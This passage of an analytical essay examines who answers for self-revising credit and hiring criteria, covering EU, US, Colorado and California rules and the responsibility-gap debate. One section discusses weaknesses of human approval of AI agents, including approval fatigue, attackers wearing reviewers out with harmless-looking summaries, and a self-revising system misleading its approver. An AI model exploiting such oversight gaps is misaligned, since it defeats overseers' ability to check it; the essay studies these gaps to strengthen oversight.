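The cut to 36% is unforeseen, but because the system's purpose is still to assess loan applicants, the cut is substantial only if it affects compliance. If the documentation reports that the system wrongly refuses 4% of good borrowers, and the cut raises that to 8%, the provider can no longer rely on its assessment of accuracy. The cut might also mostly affect young applicants and create a risk of discrimination that the provider had not considered. If neither happens, version 7 could break the lender's own revision rule without being a substantial modification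 under the Act.

The provider might be tempted to declare a range from 20% to 60%, so that almost no change would be unforeseen. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, which the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) published in June 2026, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad range should take more work, because the provider has to assess everything in it. But no outsider checks a credit provider's assessment before launch, so a careless provider could declare the range and skip most of the testing.

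The provider must also list predetermined changes in the instructions for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. If the lender bought its system from a vendor, it would therefore know the permitted range of changes. If it then made a substantial modification, it would become the provider and take over the provider's duties. CERRE found no direct duty in the Act for the lender to tell the vendor about the modification.

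### Logs, feedback loops and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations that could lead to a substantial modification or a risk of harm, and support later monitoring. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a credit system, it requires traceability appropriate to the purpose. A lender could argue that the date and outcome of each decision are enough, but an auditor could not recover version 7 from those.

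Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For the refusal of 5 March, the six-month minimum would end in early September, about when the applicant complains. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires, and may have to keep them longer.

Article 15(4) covers the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence the data it later learns from. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The lender's cut to 36% could start such a loop. The random approvals discussed earlier would be one suitable measure, though the Act doesn't name them.

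Article 72 adds an element of the third position by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that the system still complies. Providers write the monitoring plan in advance and keep it with the technical documentation. A provider could use the sequential tests described earlier for this monitoring, but the article does not require it to hire an independent auditor or publish its findings.

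### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

None of these high-risk duties applied to the lender in December 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to two fixed dates. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

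Systems already in use before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches its self-adjusting system in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years. It could argue that when a system built to adjust its limit does so, its design has not changed. That argument seems reasonable for a change from 40% to 39%, but weaker for a system that has started to use new facts about applicants. The rule also gives the lender a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even when a redesign would improve it.

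Providers also lack official examples of what counts as a substantial modification. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on this but sets no deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published them as of December 2026.

### CERRE's borderline cases

CERRE worked through several cases that the guidelines would have to settle. In one, a retailer's personnel department adjusts a system that ranks job applicants. It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor provided. No code or training data changes, but the system may now carry different risks. In a second version, the department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

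The lender's limit most resembles the retailer's cut-off. CERRE does not decide whether either change is substantial, which it says depends partly on what the initial assessment covered. It recommends that the Commission publish criteria for substantial changes, such as a significant change in accuracy or bias, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It would exempt routine updates from the regime so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems.

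That last recommendation suits companies that update often. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, but states that the work is independent. The paper also addresses the opposite risk, that many small updates, none of them substantial, could together become a substantial modification. It suggests checking for this periodically, though it says the Commission should weigh the check against the extra work. For the lender, this check would work much like the budget for total change described earlier.

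A new assessment may also be less work than it sounds. CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For example, a lender that changed only its limit could reuse its evidence about data security but would have to redo its analysis of who gets refused.

The scheme fits general-purpose assistants badly, because they often have no initial assessment to compare with. CERRE gives the example of personnel staff who use an assistant to summarise CVs and gradually start using it to compare candidates. Nobody decides to deploy a recruitment system, and no version of the assistant clearly marks the change of purpose. An agent might also end up doing such work as part of a broader task, raising the question of who would be responsible.

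### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI-based medical software it had authorised so far typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a device that kept learning might have needed repeated applications. The FDA proposed that manufacturers could instead use the original application to describe the changes they expected and how they would control them.

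Congress gave the idea a clear legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make changes that are consistent with the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

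- The description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It states whether the software makes the change automatically or a person does, and whether every device gets the same change.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

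The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA decides whether to authorise the plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, a significant change outside it needs a new application.

The lender's equivalent description would be the range from 38% to 42%. Its protocol would specify the repayment data and the tests, much as Akhtyamov's simulated gate did, and its impact assessment would estimate who would be refused at each limit. The main difference from the EU's credit rules is that a public authority reviews the plan before the first change.

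US law also prevents a series of planned changes from shifting the baseline for new medical devices. Many new devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before any changes made under the plan.

Manufacturers have used these plans, at least one of them before Congress acted. In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides medical staff as they take an ultrasound image of the heart, and the manufacturer had included a change control plan. This authorisation shows that a plan can pass review, but not how common such plans have become or whether the updated devices serve patients better.

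A change control plan for one device can miss effects on others. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise an alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold using the first one's risk score. The first vendor recalibrates its model under its plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the scores now mean something different, the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it, and an auditor who checked each product against its own plan would find nothing wrong.

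### The two gaps in US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor such models, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

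The definition leaves out deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind their design or use. This makes some sense, because validating a model includes comparing its estimates with what happened, and a rule that only carries out a policy makes no estimate. An auditor has to compare such a rule with the policy and the law instead. Colorado's benefits tables needed that check but did not get it before launch. A bank that audits only the systems on its list of models could also leave such rules unchecked.

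The exclusion also depends on where a rule came from, even when applicants would see no difference. The 40% limit is probably not a model if a credit committee chose it by custom, but it may be part of one if analysts derived it from a statistical study of defaults.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers frozen credit models and models that learn from repayment data, but not plain rule tables or agents that rewrite their own instructions. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

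The second exclusion leaves auditors without a ready-made standard for agents. Lending law still applies to the bank, and the bank can write its own policy for agents and have them audited against it. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable requirements, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. If an audit found that a bank had never validated its credit model, supervisors would not object merely because this departs from the guidance.

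### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the second gap on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents as well as anything more advanced. In the framework, the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at. It states that the April principles still apply to other models and that the new document is more relevant to generative and agentic systems.

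The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Some fixed rules therefore come under scrutiny again, provided an agent acts on them.

A bank may also write down what an agent is and isn't meant to do, both before deployment and after a material change. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests stating these boundaries in testable terms. An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The lender's cut to 36% could count as such a failure if the lender had written down the 38% to 42% range.

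The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that rapidly changing uses may need more frequent audits. None of the three firms gives a specific frequency, such as one audit for every ten versions, so a bank and its examiner could reasonably disagree about how often to audit.

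The framework also covers records and vendors. An article on the bulletin in the National Law Review mentions records detailed enough to reconstruct the AI's significant actions. For an agent, that would require the fuller decision record described earlier. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that banks should consider whether their contracts require vendors to give advance notice of material model changes. Such notice would help with the silent changes to hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues looked for, but only if the vendor considers a change material.

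Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives the most specific account for lending. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, and underwriting in which AI assists a person in the second. The scoring partly depends on whether the bank can trace an output to a reason sufficient for an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that US lenders must send to people they refuse. If a system goes wrong, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that it has put things right.

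This is advice to examiners about what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It combines elements of the fourth position, such as limits on what an agent may do, with monitoring of results. Its effect will depend on how examiners use it, and by December 2026 they had been using it for only a few weeks at most.

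### Colorado's duty to explain each decision

A 2024 Colorado law required companies to manage the risks of AI systems used for important decisions, assess their impact and keep testing them for discrimination. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. An article for employers in the National Law Review describes the change as a move from compliance built around the system to accountability built around the decision.

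Under the new law, an employer that uses an automated tool in an adverse decision has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can see the data used, correct mistakes and ask for a human review, and the employer must provide that review to the extent commercially reasonable. If the employer has already filled the job, it may not have to reconsider. An employer has 60 days to fix a violation after receiving notice from the state's attorney general.

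The law also requires developers to notify deployers of material updates. Deployers need this notice to explain their decisions. For example, a deployer that doesn't know a scoring rule has become stricter cannot tell a rejected applicant about the change.

These duties do not limit how often a criterion may change, but they make good records more valuable. An employer with 30 days to explain a decision may replace the version used to make it before the explanation is due. The lender's version 7, for example, lasted only six days. The National Law Review article advises employers to document their reasons when they make a decision, not reconstruct them afterwards.

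However, the description of the tool's role may not reveal that the criterion had changed. An employer could truthfully write that an automated score was too low without mentioning that the pass mark had gone up two days earlier. The right to correct data would help someone whose work history was recorded incorrectly, but not someone who objects only to the new pass mark. That person would have to rely on the human review, and the article has no rule on which pass mark the reviewer should apply.

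Dropping the general duty to test systems also has a drawback, because explanations of single refusals do not show whether a company refuses one group too often. According to the article, the new records may make such patterns easier to find, and laws against discrimination still apply. But somebody has to collect and compare the records, and the new law does not require employers to commission a bias audit.

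### California's notice and assessment rules

California's privacy regulator has rules for automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. Under those duties, businesses must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it was used in a decision about them. Much of a lender's data falls outside these rules because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

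A business must also assess the privacy risks of this use, and update the assessment within 45 days of a material change. A system that revises itself every week could go through six versions in that time, so the assessment would be more useful if it covered a range of permitted changes, as an FDA plan does. Separate California rules on employment, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, whereas the EU's minimum for logs is six months.

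### What each regime requires when a criterion changes

The table compares the regimes as they stood in December 2026. For the EU, it also includes the deployer's duty to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. For medical devices, it includes the FDA's recommendation that labelling include information for users about changes made under a plan.

| Regime and status | What may change without new approval | What to record | Whom to tell |
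|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit systems; applies from 2 December 2027 | Changes planned in the initial assessment, and unplanned ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Planned changes, monitoring plan and automatic logs | Deployers, about planned changes; applicants, about the use of the system |
| FDA change control plans; in force | Changes that follow the authorised plan | The plan, and the tests of each change | The FDA, in the original application; users, through the labelling |
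| US model-risk guidance of April 2026; not binding | Any change, since the guidance requires no approval | Nothing compulsory; the guidance advises validation and monitoring | Nobody outside the bank |
| OCC framework of November 2026; advice for examiners | Any change, though examiners may ask how the bank controlled it | Nothing compulsory; banks may record purpose, material changes and significant actions | Nobody under the framework itself; contracts may require vendors to tell the bank |
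| Colorado SB 26-189; signed 14 May 2026 | Any change, since the duties attach to decisions | Enough to explain a decision and show the data used | The person affected, within 30 days; deployers, about material updates |
| California privacy rules; duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Any change, but a material one requires an updated risk assessment within 45 days | The risk assessment | People affected, before use and on request |

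## Who answers for a criterion that no person wrote

A fixed criterion leaves little doubt about who answers for a refusal. If a credit committee set the 40% limit, the committee answers for the choice of number, and the staff who run the software answer for whether it was applied correctly. When the system lowers the limit to 36% by itself, the staff can still show that it applied 36% correctly, but there is no author to defend the number. Most of the legal duties in the previous section fall on companies, so the refused applicant knows where to send her complaint, but not whether anyone there can justify the limit.

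### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator by describing how the machine will react. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

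A manual cannot fully describe a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap", a situation in which nobody has enough control over the machine to answer for what it does.

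His argument rests on five premises, which fit the lender's self-adjusting limit to different degrees:

1. Programmers lose control over the finished product, because they do not know its exact code and cannot check it for errors. This is true of a neural network. The lender's limit is one number that anyone can read and change back, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct information stored in explicit form.
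2. The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour, so the initial program no longer settles what it will do. Repayment data did cause the cut to 36%. But people at the lender chose to feed the system those data, and they could have limited how strongly it reacted to one bad month.
3. A machine that has to adapt must learn while in use, and it will make mistakes as it learns. A lender does learn from a loan that goes bad. It learned nothing from refusing the applicant with a ratio of 38%, because it never saw whether she would have repaid.
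4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch. The lender's system produced twelve versions in a year, and a person could have reviewed each of them.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks. Lenders can manage with limits that a committee changes from time to time, even if they react to losses more slowly.

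The argument is therefore weak for the lender's limit but stronger for a neural network that updates itself after every loan, since nobody can read such a model or review 100,000 updates a year. Even then, lenders can probably do without one. If a lender could have used a simpler system, it chose to give up the control it now says it lacked.

### Replies to Matthias

One reply is that people can answer for the choice to deploy a system that revises itself. Matthias anticipated this in a footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of their dangers. He treated this as a different point, however, and added that there might have been no safe alternative. The lender did have a safe alternative. It could not have predicted a limit of 36%, but it could have predicted that a limit without bounds would sometimes move too far.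 A dog's owner is likewise responsible for letting it loose near a cycle path, even without knowing which cyclist it will knock over.

This reply does not cover every bad result. Suppose the lender sets a narrow range, tests the system well and checks it often. The system then moves the limit to 38% on good evidence and refuses a man with a ratio of 39% who would have repaid. Nobody did anything wrong, and a careful committee could have made the same mistake with a fixed limit, so self-revision did not create this part of the gap.

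Another reply is that liability need not depend on blame, so an injured person can be compensated even if nobody is at fault. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often separates them. In many countries an employer pays for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

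Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides responses into those that are sceptical of such gaps, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but thinks we need not be too concerned about them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

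Whether Königs is right depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. According to Matthias, when we call a person responsible we may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment or praise. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the present dispute to an older one about how much those reactions matter. The refused applicant probably needs an explanation more than someone to resent, because she needs it to decide whether to appeal, pay off a credit card or try another lender. Having no one to blame may still do some harm, since people who expect to be blamed for a bad system have a reason to check it.

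*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control helps in the lender's case. If the lender has lost its logs, somebody may be responsible for the cut although no one can find out who. If a clerk has to sign every refusal but cannot change the limit, the signer is known but has no control.

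Matthias's 2004 paper was concerned that nobody had enough control, but his emphasis seems to have shifted since. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that to close the gap, society has to confront big companies such as Google and Apple, as well as wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His concern there is that people who have control escape the consequences. This is closer to what happened in Robodebt, where the formula never changed by itself and officials had warnings that it was unlawful.

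### Approval of every change by a person

A lender that wants someone to answer for each limit could have a person approve every change. The approver could then answer for the new limit as its author would, provided they really examined it. Someone who approves twelve limits a year has time to do that. An agent that edits its own instructions may propose hundreds of changes. Most of the recent evidence on approvals at that rate comes from programmers who supervise coding agents.

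Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, which describes the results second-hand, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

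Fatigue explains only part of this, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used its comparison to justify letting software do the checking by default. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Users may disagree with plans more often than with small requests, but they may also read one plan more carefully than the fiftieth request. If so, the lender should ask its approver to judge a few substantial changes instead of many small ones.

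Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews (11,429 in all). Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code also fell, from an average of 1.01 in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

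Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Nearly two thirds of the later reviews still ended without an approval, so these reviewers were not approving everything automatically.

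Reviewers can also check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while they missed defects that produced no visible error. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. The lender's approver might confirm that a new limit is a valid number and that the software runs, without checking whether people between 36% and 40% default more often.

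Approval prompts often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not its effect on the files. These figures don't measure how often approval works, because people rarely report problems that a reviewer prevented.

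Some direct evidence comes from lending and hiring, though it concerns approval of individual decisions, not of changes to a criterion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), had 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Participants had either no AI advice, advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, or advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants without advice tended to favour women, while those advised by the discriminatory model favoured men.

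Even when the model clearly recommended one applicant, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They partly overrode the advice to suit their own preferences, so their frequent intervention did not remove the bias. Each participant made only twelve choices, so the study does not test what happens at high volume.

Companies have begun to ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft would send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Even without an attacker, a self-revising system could mislead its approver if it writes the only summary of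 the change it proposes. Sending only large changes to a person also lets small ones accumulate unless the lender limits the total.

It is hard to predict how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A lender that relies on approvals should therefore measure whether they work. It could slip known bad changes into the queue and count how many the approver catches. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one person. If the approver catches only one planted change in ten, the lender should not treat the approver's signature as evidence that anyone checked the criterion. Blaming the approver for the other nine would repeat the injustice Matthias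 described, because the approver had no real chance to control those changes.

### Approval of the revision rule only

The lender could instead have a person approve the revision rule and leave each change to the gate. The person makes one careful decision and answers for what the rule foreseeably lets through. Someone who approves a range of 20–60% to avoid further questions can fairly be asked to defend a cut to 25%.

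It is less clear whether the approver can justify a particular refusal. The system refused the man with a ratio of 39% after moving the limit to 38%, within the permitted range of 38% to 42%. The approver can tell him why all five limits are acceptable, what repayment data the rule requires before the limit falls to 38%, and that the log contains such data. This is about as good as a committee's defence of a fixed limit, since the committee never considered him individually either.

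The approver is in a weaker position if the criterion is a learned model or a long text that the system wrote. Such a criterion has too many possible versions to consider beforehand, so the approver can only say that this one passed the tests. Matthias argues that test statistics do not settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors.

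He may be too strict, because general evidence can be a good reason for an individual decision. A doctor can justify a treatment by how similar patients fared. But the evidence has to be about people like the person asking. If the lender tells the man with a ratio of 39% only that the new version was right in 97% of past cases, he has nothing to dispute. If the lender tells him that borrowers with his level of debt and income missed payments twice as often as others, he can reply that his income has just risen.

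The lender could therefore appoint a reviewer who must examine the logged change whenever a refused applicant complains, and who may reverse it. If the system changes 1,000 times in a year and 40 people complain, the reviewer has at most 40 changes to study and can spend hours on each. Many people never complain, so the reviewer should also examine a random sample of changes. The applicant still gets a justification only after the refusal, whereas a committee could have prepared one beforehand.

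### Strict liability of the operator

Under strict liability, the operator pays for harm that its system causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. The applicant does not have to show that a named employee should have foreseen version 7. Strict liability suits self-revising systems because the lender chose the system, holds its logs and profits from it.

The law would first have to say which refusals count as harm, since a lender normally has no duty to lend. It could not sensibly count every refusal of someone who would have repaid, because any limit excludes some of these people and nobody can tell who they are. A narrower definition could cover refusals made under a version of the criterion that broke the law or the revision rule. If it also covered refusals made under changes that the lender later withdrew as mistakes, lenders would have a reason never to admit a mistake, so an independent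 auditor would need to decide which changes were mistakes.

Suppose the cut to 36% broke the revision rule, and the system refused 600 people who would have passed under the 40% limit. If each of them paid $400 more for a loan elsewhere, they lost $240,000 in total. If only one in ten makes a claim, the lender pays $24,000, which may be less than a better gate would cost. Strict liability gives the lender a strong reason to be careful only if the lender must also find and pay the people who did not claim.

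Liability could also push lenders away from self-revision even where a committee would make more mistakes. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same liability to wrongful refusals under fixed criteria. Insurance would spread the cost, and an insurer might require good logs before offering cover. None of these measures gives the applicant an explanation, and a lender may choose to keep paying for wrongful refusals if that is cheaper than fixing the system.

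California has adopted a weaker measure. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law stops short of strict liability, because the defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far someone else was at fault. A lender sued there could not argue that its system had lowered the limit on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen a cut to 36%. Part of Matthias's argument remains available in court, although it would be a poor defence for a lender that had set no bounds.

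### Changes of role that nobody approved

A system's role can change without any change to its criterion. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, warns that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its practical role shifts. Staff may start to defer to a tool that was meant only to support their decisions, until the human signature becomes a formality. A company may begin to rank documents with a model it adopted to summarise them. A provider's routine update can also alter a system's behaviour without triggering a new review, because the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

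Suppose the lender introduced its 40% limit only to signal that a loan officer should look more closely. In the first year, officers accepted 30% of the applicants it flagged. Two years later, they accept 1%. An admission gate would have nothing to test, because neither the number nor the software has changed, but the limit now determines the outcome of almost every case it flags. The committee approved it as a prompt for review and never considered whether 40% was a fair ground for refusal.

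Erpenbach's remedy is a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when people approved it. Under her proposal, major model updates, changes of provider and new links with other tools may lead company boards to reopen the approval. At each review, the board would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role is still the approved one. The review would work alongside approval workflows and audit trails, which she calls the backbone of responsible use.

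Her short article presents no data, only an argument, so it cannot show how often roles shift or whether such reviews catch the shifts. A review could easily become a formality. To make that less likely, the lender could require figures, such as how often officers depart from the system's suggestion, and have officers decide a few cases before seeing the suggestion. A falling rate of departures does not prove that officers have stopped thinking, because the system may have improved. The board can still learn from it that the people who approved a system to give warnings may now be answering for refusals, and that someone should either approve the new role or restore the old one.

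### Who can explain, correct and compensate

The table shows how these points apply to a refused applicant if the gated system keeps full logs and the freely self-revising system has no bounds and only partial logs.

| Criterion | Who can explain the refusal | Who can correct it | Who can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The committee, for the limit; the staff who run the software, for its application | The committee can change the limit, and staff can reverse a misapplied decision | The lender, or the vendor if its software was faulty |
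| Revised behind a gate | The person who approved the revision rule, for the range and the tests; a named reviewer with the logs, for the particular change | The reviewer can restore an earlier version and reopen refusals; only an authorised person can amend the rule | The lender, or the vendor if its gate let through a change that the rule forbade |
| Freely self-revised | Possibly nobody; the manager who deployed the system can explain only that choice | Staff can switch the system off and decide the case afresh, but may be unable to find others it wronged | The lender, though without strict liability the applicant may be unable to prove fault |
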